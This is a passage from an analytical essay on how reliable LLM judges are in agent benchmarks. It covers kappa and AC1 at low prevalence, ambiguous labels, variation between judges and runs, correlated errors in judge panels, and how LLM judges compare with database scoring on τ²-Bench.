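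A judge with the same error rates for every model leaves the expected order alone on a single dimension, but it can reverse the order in a composite, because it shrinks the gap on its own dimension and leaves the gaps on the coded dimensions at full size. Suppose Agent B is truly 15 points more compliant, but the judge's J is only 0.3. The observed gap is then 4.5 points, which adds 0.9 to Agent B's composite, and Agent A wins by 0.7. With these weights, the wrong agent comes first whenever J is below about 0.53, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Judge noise can therefore give a dimension too little influence by shrinking real differences between models, or too much by adding false ones.

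### Do very noisy judges still pick the better agent?

Some practitioners think the worry about noise is overdone. Mishler makes the clearest case for this in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, an article published by TensorZero, which makes tools for building LLM applications. Mishler argues that a noisy evaluator can help choose between two agents even though it can't be trusted on a single output. The choice requires only the agents' averages, and errors on individual outputs tend to cancel in an average.

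Crayton derived the rule that the observed gap between two agents' scores is the true gap plus the difference between the judge's mean errors in scoring them.

The evaluator can be badly wrong on individual outputs, and even biased overall, and still pick the better agent. It picks the worse agent only if its average error raises that agent's score, relative to the better agent's, by more than the true gap between them.

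The algebra is right, and it fits the judge from the start of this section, which overstates the careful agent's rate by 4.5 points and the careless agent's by 3.5. These errors differ even though the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents, because the agents' true rates differ and so the judge has different numbers of chances to err in each direction. If a judge has the same error rates for both agents and a positive J, this difference can only shrink the gap between them, not reverse it.

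Picking a winner also takes fewer runs than proving a difference. With 200 runs per agent, the judge with a J of 0.75 would rank the careful agent first about 87% of the time, compared with 98% for perfect labels. A developer choosing between two prompts might reasonably accept that error rate. The word "very" in Mishler's title is harder to defend when the behaviour is rare. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.80 has a J of 0.3, and would need about 18,200 runs per agent to detect the same difference at the usual standard.

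Mishler also tested the idea on five tasks, with 25 agent variants per task and 50 transcripts per variant, using outcomes computed by code as the ground truth. On Wordle, a word-guessing game, the evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the outcomes of individual runs but 0.96 with the variants' average outcomes. Across each task's 300 pairs of variants, the evaluators picked the better variant 97% of the time on grid navigation, 87% on Wordle, 82% on one data-extraction task, and 64% on both a second data-extraction task and business management.

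These conditions were fairly favourable. A language model wrote each evaluator using a training set and was told to match the true metric as closely as possible, but a benchmark that needs a judge often has no such metric. The variants also differed in both prompt and underlying model, so many pairs probably had very different true averages. Those averages came from the same 50 transcripts that the evaluator scored, so the test measures how well it ranked those runs, not how well 50 runs identify the better variant.

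The main weakness, which Mishler acknowledges, is that an evaluator might give extra credit to polished outputs whether or not they are correct. If one agent's outputs are more polished, the average converges to a biased value as more data is added. Strongly correlated runs can also keep errors from cancelling, and an offline ranking may not hold for the cases an agent encounters after deployment.

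The remaining empirical question is how differences in judge error compare with differences between agents. Li's coding agents solved between 20% and 78% of the issues, and the judges ranked them well over that wide range. The judges' rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the test-based ranking, which means they put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the right order. But Li also examined 20 pairs of successive versions, the comparison a developer makes before a release. Half of those pairs differed by less than five points on the tests, and the judges' average error in the difference was 3.8 points. In 8 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in 3 it failed to show an improvement that the tests could confirm.

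The judges did not turn a clear improvement into a clear decline in any of those 60 comparisons. Their decisions disagreed with the tests 18% of the time, compared with about 33% for a simulated judge with no differential error. This fits with the judges' bias toward stronger agents, which widens true gaps. Mishler's argument is therefore a good guide for discarding the weaker half of the candidates, but a poor reason to trust the order of the top three on a leaderboard, where a bias of a few points is as large as the gaps between models.

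## Why do raters agree so poorly on rare behaviours?

Some of the failures that benchmark designers most want to count, such as an agent refunding the wrong person, may occur in only one run in a hundred. At that rate, two competent raters can give the same label to 90% of transcripts and still have a kappa close to zero. Much of this follows from how kappa is calculated, and it applies to human raters as much as to LLM judges.

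### The same two raters at two prevalences

Suppose two raters look for skipped confirmations. Each has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. They label 10,000 transcripts, and the agent skipped the confirmation in half of them:

| 50% prevalence | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 doesn't flag | Total |
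|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 4,062 | 688 | 4,750 |
| Rater 1 doesn't flag | 688 | 4,562 | 5,250 |
| Total | 4,750 | 5,250 | 10,000 |

Then they label another 10,000, and this time the agent skipped it in only 1%:

| 1% prevalence | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 106 | 479 | 585 |
| Rater 1 doesn't flag | 479 | 8,936 | 9,415 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

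In the second table, both raters flag 81 of the 100 true cases (100 × 0.90 × 0.90) and about 25 of the 9,900 other runs (9,900 × 0.05 × 0.05), for a total of 106 transcripts. The other cells are calculated the same way.

In the first table, the raters agree on 86.2% of transcripts. Chance agreement would be 0.475² + 0.525², or about 50.1%, so kappa is about 0.72. In the second, they agree on 90.4%, but chance agreement would be 0.0585² + 0.9415², or about 89.0%. Kappa therefore falls to 0.014 / 0.110, or about 0.13, even though the raters are as good as before and their raw agreement is higher.

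For two raters with the same error rates and independent errors, kappa simplifies to

κ = J² × x(1 − x) / [q(1 − q)]

where x is the prevalence and q is the share of transcripts each rater flags. The top line is the variation in the flags that comes from real differences between transcripts, and the bottom line is all the variation in the flags. Going from 50% to 1% prevalence cuts x(1 − x) by a factor of 25. It cuts q(1 − q) by a factor of only 4.5, because the raters go on flagging 5% of ordinary runs by mistake. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives a similar formula for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity. In that formula too, kappa falls to zero as a behaviour becomes very rare or nearly universal, unless the raters are perfect.

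Rarity lowers kappa by magnifying the effect of false positives. Two perfect raters would still have a kappa of 1 at any prevalence where both labels occur. If both raters caught every true case, kappa at 1% prevalence would rise only from 0.13 to 0.16. If they instead kept their sensitivity of 90% but improved their specificity from 95% to 99.8%, it would rise to about 0.73.

### Most of the flags are false

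Each rater in the second table flags 585 transcripts, of which 90 are true cases and 495 are false alarms, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. At 50% prevalence, 95% of the same rater's flags were correct.

Agreement on positives leaves out the transcripts that neither rater flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both raters:

2 × 106 / (585 + 585) ≈ 0.18

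If one of these raters flags a transcript, there is only an 18% chance that the other does too. The equivalent figure for unflagged transcripts is 95%. Nearly all of the raw agreement comes from transcripts that neither rater flagged.

Counting only the transcripts that both raters flag would help a lot here. Of those 106, 81 are true cases, so 77% of the shared flags are correct, but this method misses 19 of the 100 true cases. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent, which is optimistic for LLM judges that may have learned the same habits. If the two raters made exactly the same mistakes, kappa would be 1 and 85% of the flags would still be false, so a high kappa on a rare behaviour doesn't prove that the flags are right.

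### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Raters can have high raw agreement but low kappa, which Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. In an example from Gwet, two raters both say "plus" on 118 of 125 cases and disagree on the other seven, so they never both say "minus". They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet kappa is about −0.02.

Gwet thinks these raters are reliable and that kappa's chance term is at fault, because it treats every label as a random draw, whereas a competent rater knows the answer in most cases and guesses only in a few. His alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa with a different chance term:

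Pe = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two raters' flag rates. The reasoning is that a guessing rater flips a fair coin, so a lot of guessing would pull the labels towards an even split. If the labels are very lopsided, there can't have been much guessing, so there is little chance agreement to subtract.

For the 1% table, π is 0.0585, so the chance term is 0.110 and AC1 is (0.904 − 0.110) / (1 − 0.110), or about 0.89. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives Landis and Koch's widely used scale for kappa, on which values of 0.81 and above are "almost perfect". These raters reach that level even though 85% of their flags are false.

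AC1 can look this good because it counts the 8,936 shared non-flags as agreement and then subtracts very little for chance. A judge that knows nothing doesn't have to flip a fair coin. It might answer "no violation" almost every time and flag the odd transcript at random. Two judges doing this independently at a rate of 5.85% would get an AC1 of about 0.88:

| | Two raters, 50% prevalence | Same raters, 1% prevalence | Random flags, 1% prevalence |
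|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 15% | 1% |

On AC1, raters with a J of 0.85 are almost indistinguishable from raters with a J of zero.

Vach and Gerke (2023) conclude in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the two coefficients measure different things and that nobody should use kappa's scale to interpret AC1 values. When two raters' labels are unrelated, kappa is always 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative. At a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa falls.

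Kappa also has defenders who don't regard its behaviour as a paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who say it is well known that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. The formula with J supports this reading. If almost every transcript is the same, the raters have little real variation to detect, and even a few mistakes will outweigh it.

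One practical advantage of AC1 is its stability. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They don't say which coefficient is best, and they recommend choosing the main one before seeing the results.

A benchmark designer has to decide whether raters deserve credit for agreeing that a behaviour did not occur. For an engineer checking an aircraft for defects, confirming that a defect is absent is a large part of the job. But if people disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, adding twenty other animals to the form will raise their agreement without making them any better at telling rabbits from ducks. For the same reason, a benchmark whose judge works through a long checklist of violations, most of which never occur, can report excellent overall agreement.

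A leaderboard's violation rate depends on the flags, so kappa's 0.13 describes the 1% table more fairly than AC1's 0.89. AC1 is harmless as an extra figure, but it is misleading as the main one. Readers still can't tell from kappa alone whether the raters are poor or the sample is lopsided. The simplest remedy is to print the four counts of the two-way table, so that readers can calculate all the agreement figures. A shorter report should give raw agreement, each rater's flag rate, agreement on positives and on negatives, and kappa with its interval. If one rater is a trusted human reference, the report should add the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of its flags that are correct.

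The interval matters because these figures can depend on very few transcripts. In a random sample of 200 transcripts at 1% prevalence, each rater would flag about 12, and both would flag about two of the same ones. Getting a firmer estimate requires labelling far more transcripts or choosing a sample with more of the likely cases.

### When nearly every label is the same

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort 6,675 malicious requests into those that ask for working code and those that ask for information. These are single requests, not agent transcripts, but they show the effect of prevalence unusually well because the same judges applied the same instructions to eight source datasets. Across all the requests, a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.767. On three datasets with a substantial mix of labels, it ranged from 0.664 to 0.910. On four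 datasets where the majority vote was "code" for more than 99% of requests, it ranged from −0.006 to −0.081, although pairs of judges agreed on 85% to 99% of labels.

Young and Moody treat kappa as uninformative on those four datasets and report the average raw agreement instead. This suits their purpose because the majority label is hardly in doubt, but it would be a bad rule for a benchmark meant to find the exceptions. On RedCode, a set of 160 requests aimed at coding agents, all five judges agreed on 100 requests and split four to one on the other 60. No two judges ever agreed that a request was for information, and their 85% agreement was slightly below the 86% expected by chance at their labelling rates.

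RedCode may contain no requests for information. If so, the 60 lone votes are mistakes, and the dataset can't show whether these judges would recognise such a request. Their good results on the mixed datasets suggest that they usually would.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. One model rewrote 45 starting prompts until a small target model gave a response that counted as a failure. Three judges voted on each response, and a fourth model decided when they split. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. The kappas match the 30 prompts of the pilot, not the full 45, so their exact values are uncertain. The three judges cast seven "pass" votes in total, each on a different response, so, as on RedCode, no two judges ever gave the rare label to the same response.

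The design made that more likely because the attack continued until there was a confirmed failure. A response that all three judges passed would have led to another attempt instead of entering the final sample. Removing the cases where judges agree on the rare label reliably produces a low kappa.

Khandelwal recommends looking at splits by task type, which is more useful here. The judges split on 5 of 15 instruction-following prompts, 2 of 15 tool-use prompts and none of the 15 reasoning prompts. One split came from a prompt that asked for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. The target model wrote several paragraphs, and two judges failed it while one passed it. Khandelwal had written a rule in advance that the sentence limit took priority, so the judge that passed it was wrong. Without that rule, either verdict would have been defensible.

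### When more than one label is reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this problem rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A single rater can think that more than one label is correct because the definition is vague or the context is missing. In the Mei Davis task, the customer might say "do the bottle then" before the agent has listed the details of the return. A rater could reasonably count that as confirmation or not. If the form allows only one answer, two raters who see the case the same way may still tick different boxes.

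Borderline cases are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare, because they can easily outnumber the clear violations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are clear violations and another 300 are borderline. A strict rater flags all 400 and a lenient rater flags just the 100. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on 97% of transcripts, but kappa is about 0.39 and agreement on positives is 0.40.

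Collecting more single labels won't reveal whether raters disagree with each other or find both labels reasonable. If 60% of raters tick "violation", perhaps 60% are sure it is one and 40% are sure it isn't. Or perhaps 20% are sure it is one and the other 80% think both labels are reasonable, with half of them ticking "violation". Guerdan and colleagues prove that single labels can't distinguish such possibilities unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

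Guerdan and colleagues tested 8 language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. On one task about fluent writing, the estimated chance that a judge that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single labels, but Mistral Small, which came seventh of eight on that measure, was the best judge when the comparison allowed for several acceptable labels. Choosing Claude would have meant 30% worse consistency with human decisions. The 30% figure is uncertain because the human data contained only single labels, so the researchers had to simulate which others people would have accepted.

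Their first remedy is to add a "maybe" option to the form and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, raters can tick every label they would accept. For benchmarks that already have single labels, collecting both kinds of answer on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, offer a case in which rarity and unclear definitions both appear. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions on six criteria about GPT-4o mini's replies, in English and in translations into five other languages. Some replies dealt with advice and decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and others with violence and similar overt harm. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa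 does but works with any number of raters. These are the English results for two of the criteria:

| Criterion | Type of request | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | Regulated advice | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Did the model refuse? | Violence | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the reply safe? | Regulated advice | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Is the reply safe? | Violence | 92.0% | 0.60 |

Rarity explains the low alpha on refusals well. The model almost never refused to give advice, so alpha depends on a handful of labels. In Telugu, raw agreement on the same question was 99.2%, but alpha dropped to 0.05. When refusals were common, the same judges agreed very well.

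Rarity can't explain why the judges disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs of labels for the safety of advice. Most judges called most of the advice safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. If one judge out of six disagreed with all the others on every reply, raw agreement would fall to 67%, so Haiku alone could account for much of the disagreement. Haiku was also fairly consistent with itself, giving the same safety label to 85% of pairs of paraphrased replies, with an alpha of 0.65, which suggests a different standard more than random error.

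Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their data can't show which judge's standard is right. Someone has to decide whether financial advice from a chatbot counts as unsafe and write the answer into the judge's instructions. People also disagree on such questions, as they did about policy compliance on τ²-Bench.

### Telling the causes apart

| Main cause | Pattern in the labels | What a closer look finds |
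|---|---|---|
| Rarity magnifying a few errors | High raw agreement, few flags, low agreement on positives | The same raters' kappa recovers on a sample with more true cases |
| Judge error | Kappa stays low even when both labels are common | The transcript settles most disputes, for example through a short "yes" that the judge overlooked |
| Several reasonable labels | Flag rates differ, and the strict rater's flags include most of the lenient rater's | Raters accept both labels when the form lets them, and a more precise definition removes many disputes |

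The patterns overlap, and all three causes can affect the same dimension. For example, different flag rates can also come from a judge that errs mostly in one direction. High self-agreement doesn't rule this out, because a judge can be consistently wrong. The most useful evidence usually comes from having people read the disputed transcripts, with "both labels are reasonable" as an allowed answer.

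In the 1% table, the raters disagree on about 958 transcripts, and in about 940 of them the agent did get the confirmation. Someone reading 50 of these disputes would find about 49 clear false alarms, so a judge with better specificity is needed. In the example with a strict and a lenient rater, all 300 disputes are borderline, and a better judge wouldn't resolve them until the designer decides what counts as a confirmation.

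## How much do verdicts change when the transcripts stay the same?

A benchmark score can change between runs because the agent behaved differently or because the judge graded differently. To separate the two, researchers keep the transcripts the same and vary only the judge, its settings or the number of times it grades. Any change in the score then comes from the judging.

### Eleven judges and the same 104 runs

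Browser Use, a company that sells a cloud service for running web agents, tested this on its own benchmark. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, co-founder Zunic first shows how much the agent's results vary. GPT-5.5 attempted the same 106 web tasks five times and solved about 89 each time, but a different set each time. It solved 64 tasks in every attempt, 40 in only some and 2 in none.

Eleven judges then graded 104 of the finished runs. The most lenient judge passed 83.7% of them (87 runs) and the strictest passed 62.5% (65 runs). The judges unanimously passed 48 runs, unanimously failed 9, and disagreed on the other 47.

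Zunic concludes that 45% of the benchmark depends on the choice of judge, but that figure partly reflects the number of judges, since a run counts as disputed if even one judge dissents. If each of the 11 judges independently departed from a common verdict on 5% of runs, at least one would dissent on about 43% of runs (1 − 0.95¹¹). The 21-point range in pass rates is harder to explain this way, because the strictest and most lenient judges must have disagreed on at least 22 runs.

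The judges differ in more than strictness. The most lenient judge failed 8 runs that some other judge passed, and the strictest passed 17 that some other judge failed. If strictness were the only difference, neither would happen, and the judges would disagree on only 22 runs. Adjusting each judge for leniency therefore wouldn't make them agree.

In one disputed task, the agent had to find the follower count of a top contributor to one of a site's recommended "spaces". The recommendations were behind a login, so the agent chose a public space instead and found a contributor with 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six failed it, and either verdict is defensible. Other failures are clear but hard to find. In one 160-step run, the agent was supposed to extract listings under $2,000 but set the filter to $20,000 at step 34, and everything after that looked fine. To catch such mistakes,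 Browser Use gave its judge tools to search the transcript and open the agent's files. Zunic warns that if the pipeline cuts those files short, the judge starts calling correct answers hallucinations.

The 104 runs have human labels, but Zunic doesn't compare the eleven judges with them, so the article can't show which pass rate is closest to the truth. Browser Use also has a commercial interest in how people grade web agents.

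Changing the judge can matter much less. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, compared a DeepSeek judge with a Qwen judge on 147 transcripts from seven models. The judges gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items, for a kappa of about 0.72. Qwen was more lenient, passing 648 items that DeepSeek failed and failing only 67 that DeepSeek passed. But their rankings of the seven models had a correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to one pair of neighbours swapping places. Checklist items are narrower than the question of whether a whole task succeeded, which probably helped the judges agree.

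### Pass or fail, or a score out of 100

Zunic also ran one judge four times on the same transcripts, changing only an unnamed setting that shouldn't have affected the answer. The results moved by half a point when expressed as scores from 0 to 100 for how much of the requested outcome the agent delivered, but by 20 points when converted to pass or fail.

The cut-off between pass and fail causes the difference. With a cut-off of 50, a run whose score drops from 51 to 49 loses only two points but changes from a pass to a fail. If a fifth of the runs dropped by 2.5 points and crossed the cut-off while the rest kept their scores, the pass rate would fall by 20 percentage points and the average score by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points. That would require many runs very close to the cut-off, but larger rises and falls that cancel out in the average could produce the same result.

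A steadier scale is an improvement only if it reduces the noise more than it reduces the gaps between models. A judge that gave every run a 70 would add no noise, but its scores couldn't distinguish good agents from bad ones. Suppose two agents are 8 points apart in pass rate and 4 points apart in average score. In Zunic's figures, the pass rate moves by 20 points and the average score by 0.5, so the gap is 0.4 times the movement on the pass rate and 8 times the movement on the score. The score would lose its advantage only if its gap were 0.2 points or less, a fortieth of the gap in pass rate. That seems unlikely, but Zunic doesn't report the same models' gaps on both scales, and the 20-point swing comes from one judge and one setting.

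The designer also has to decide how to combine scores. Claude Opus beat Grok on 44 tasks by an average of 12.3 points, and Grok beat Opus on 28 tasks by an average of 26.7. Grok is therefore ahead when the margins are added up, even though Opus won more tasks. Browser Use counts wins because Zunic thinks a 90-point gap on one task is nearly always a judging error. But if the gap is real, counting wins hides a serious failure.

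### Grading the same work again

The same judge can also disagree with itself. In Yagubyan's repeated chat comparisons, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their task (the flip rate). Two fresh gradings would differ more often than that, because either one could be the minority verdict. If a task has two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, two gradings disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). With the flip rates for GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, this formula gives disagreement on about 18% of tasks.

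The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. For each judge, 8 of the 29 tasks had flip rates above 20%, and roughly as many never flipped. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 votes and reaching 95% took 11, but the less stable half of the tasks needed 15 votes to reach 90%. These figures are probably worse than usual, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were almost equally good. They also measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong.

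The overall score can stay fairly stable even when many individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade the same 500 pairs of chat answers twice with identical instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 106 prompts (21.2%). If each change is worth half a win, as when a win becomes a tie, and the directions are random, the score would typically move by ½ × √106 / 500, or about one point. Yorke's results are therefore what we would expect if the errors were mostly random.

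When the judge's instructions change, the resulting changes in outcomes don't necessarily cancel out like this. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the overall score fell by 4.09 points. Another version of the instructions, which put accuracy first, changed more individual outcomes than a plain rerun but barely moved the overall score.

On agents' work, repeatability ranges from excellent to poor:

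- In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), 553 of 556 rubric items got the same label in all three gradings.
- In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of a GPT-5.5 judge disagreed on 3.3% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.91. Each run disagreed with a human about as often.
- In *RubricCraft* (2026), between 14.5% and 16.5% of outputs changed their pass/fail verdict over three gradings when the judge worked from the original submissions rather than recalculated copies.
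- In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), two runs of the same scoring pipeline had a rank correlation of 0.76 on whether the agents' work was executable and 0.61 on safety. The safety scores moved very little, but several were near the maximum, so small changes could reorder them.

Task verdicts can be unstable even when the labels on individual rubric items rarely change. Suppose a task has 12 items and passes only if all of them pass. If regrading changes 0.5% of item labels, independently of each other, about 6% of tasks will have at least one changed label. If it changes 3.3%, about 33% will. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which grades attempts at open research problems, identifies this risk in its own all-must-pass rule.

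The effect of judge noise on a leaderboard depends on the gaps between models' scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's scoring ten times on 200 answers per task. The noise was small compared with the full range of model scores but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers, which seems right for most leaderboards that use LLM judges.

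### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each next word. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, so many designers expect identical verdicts.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested how much verdicts change on the same transcripts in aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software never set a temperature for its judge, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%. Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts more consistent, but those on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba restricted the judge to its most likely next word. Verdicts on ordinary items would presumably change less often.

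Yagubyan also found fewer flips at temperature zero. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one task still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. However, if the order of the answers was still random, a judge that always picked the first answer would also produce a rate of about 50%.

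Servers can cause differences because they process many requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in a model's calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured this on a model's answers, using code to grade them. Restarting the server changed 24.6% of the texts but only 1.4% of the grades. With software that makes the calculations independent of the mix of requests, neither changed. Judges run on the same kind of servers, so they face the same problem. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety judges changed their votes at temperature zero. It notes that this happens when a judge rates the two answers almost equally, so a changed vote may just mean that the case is close.

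Some newer models don't offer a temperature of zero. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the option. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded 23 students' notebooks five times with several models. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, gave 15 students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for only 3. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

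Running all the repeats on one day can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a test case run at temperature zero gave the same result in 9 of 10 runs one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later. Scale AI, which builds and evaluates agents for companies, reports that the results of identical chatbot evaluations changed by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. It doesn't say whether the chatbot's answers stayed fixed, so the judge may not have caused all of the change.

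### Repeatable judges with a steady bias

The largest of these audits tested repeatability and bias together. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero. They turned off response caching so each repeat was a new judgment rather than a stored copy.

They also showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no position preference should choose the first answer half the time, and position bias measures how far a judge's rate is from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, which means it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

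Of the 16 judges tested on both measures, only these two had reliability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10, so very repeatable judges aren't usually this biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002.

All of this material is pairs of single answers, not agent transcripts. A judge that reads one transcript at a time can't favour the one shown first, so the bias figures don't apply to it. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it, which could affect both measures. The general problem does occur with agents, though. Im's τ²-Bench judge repeated 98.2% of its verdicts but often disagreed with the database scoring.

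### What a panel of judges can fix

Browser Use runs its judge three times and takes the median score. If the errors of k judgments are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. Three judgments cut the typical error by 42%, and five cut it by 55%. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is instead

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

Combining judgments doesn't reduce an error they all share. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of skipped confirmations. The error rate of a majority vote on these cases is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, if the judges err independently, but it stays at 20% if they all miss the same ones.

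The median can discard a correct score. With scores of 96, 98 and 10, the average is 68 and the median is 96. The median is better if the 10 was a fluke, but worse if that judge was the only one to find the wrong price filter. If each judge has a one-in-three chance of finding such a mistake, at least two of three find it only 26% of the time, so the median catches it less often than a single judge would. Browser Use tried sending split decisions to a fourth model, but the final score became less stable. Zunic describes the median's result as "consistent, not correct" and accepts that it misses a few real bugs.

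Scale AI uses three judges with differently worded versions of the same prompt and reports that this cut variance by at least half. Three fully independent judges would cut it by two-thirds.

Using models from different companies seems like a better way to get independent errors, but it helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, with the majority label from 100 people as the reference. The effective number of judges is

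k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

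Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli included many sentences that people disagree about. But on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number was still only 2.67.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of chat answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority accuracy |
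|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would reach about 98% by majority vote. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel gained only about one point over its average member, even though its judges came from three companies. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strong judges. The effective number of judges measures redundancy, so it shouldn't be the basis for choosing a panel.

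Shared errors can also make a difference between systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, an analyst might wrongly treat the votes as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared this approach with the correct test, which counts each pair once. In one category of prompts, treating the votes as independent produced a significant difference in 79% of simulated samples, compared with 52% for the correct test. In two other categories, including maths, the choice of test changed the conclusion at most 2% of the time.

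Both studies used short texts, and judges' errors on long agent transcripts may be more or less correlated. A panel can still help decide which transcripts people should read. On Kohli's items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time when the judges split and 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. All nine were wrong on the other 9.1% of unanimous items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. People should therefore check the split decisions first, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones.

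## What do LLM judges and deterministic scorers each miss?

Adding more judges can't reveal a failure that none of them detects. Finding such failures requires scoring the same runs by different methods and having people check the results. Im did this on τ²-Bench. The judge in that study repeated 98.2% of its verdicts but agreed with the benchmark's database scoring on only 56.2% of runs.

### Four ways to score one cancellation

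In the airline run described earlier, a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the agent cancels the booking anyway. Im scored this run and 2,159 others in four ways:

- Database scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The booking should still exist, so the run fails.
- The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, the tool calls and the customer's instructions, but not the answer key or the airline's policy. It passes the run.
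- A policy-aware version of the judge also reads the full policy document.
- A write check compares two facts: whether the task calls for a change to the database (a write), and whether the agent made one. This task calls for no write, so the run fails.

The write check is a few lines of code that ignore what was written. Im included it as a baseline that other methods should beat.

Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks 12 times. Database scoring passed 1,153 of the 2,160 runs (53.4%), and the judge passed 2,065 (95.6%). The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that database scoring failed, and it failed only 17 of the runs that database scoring passed.

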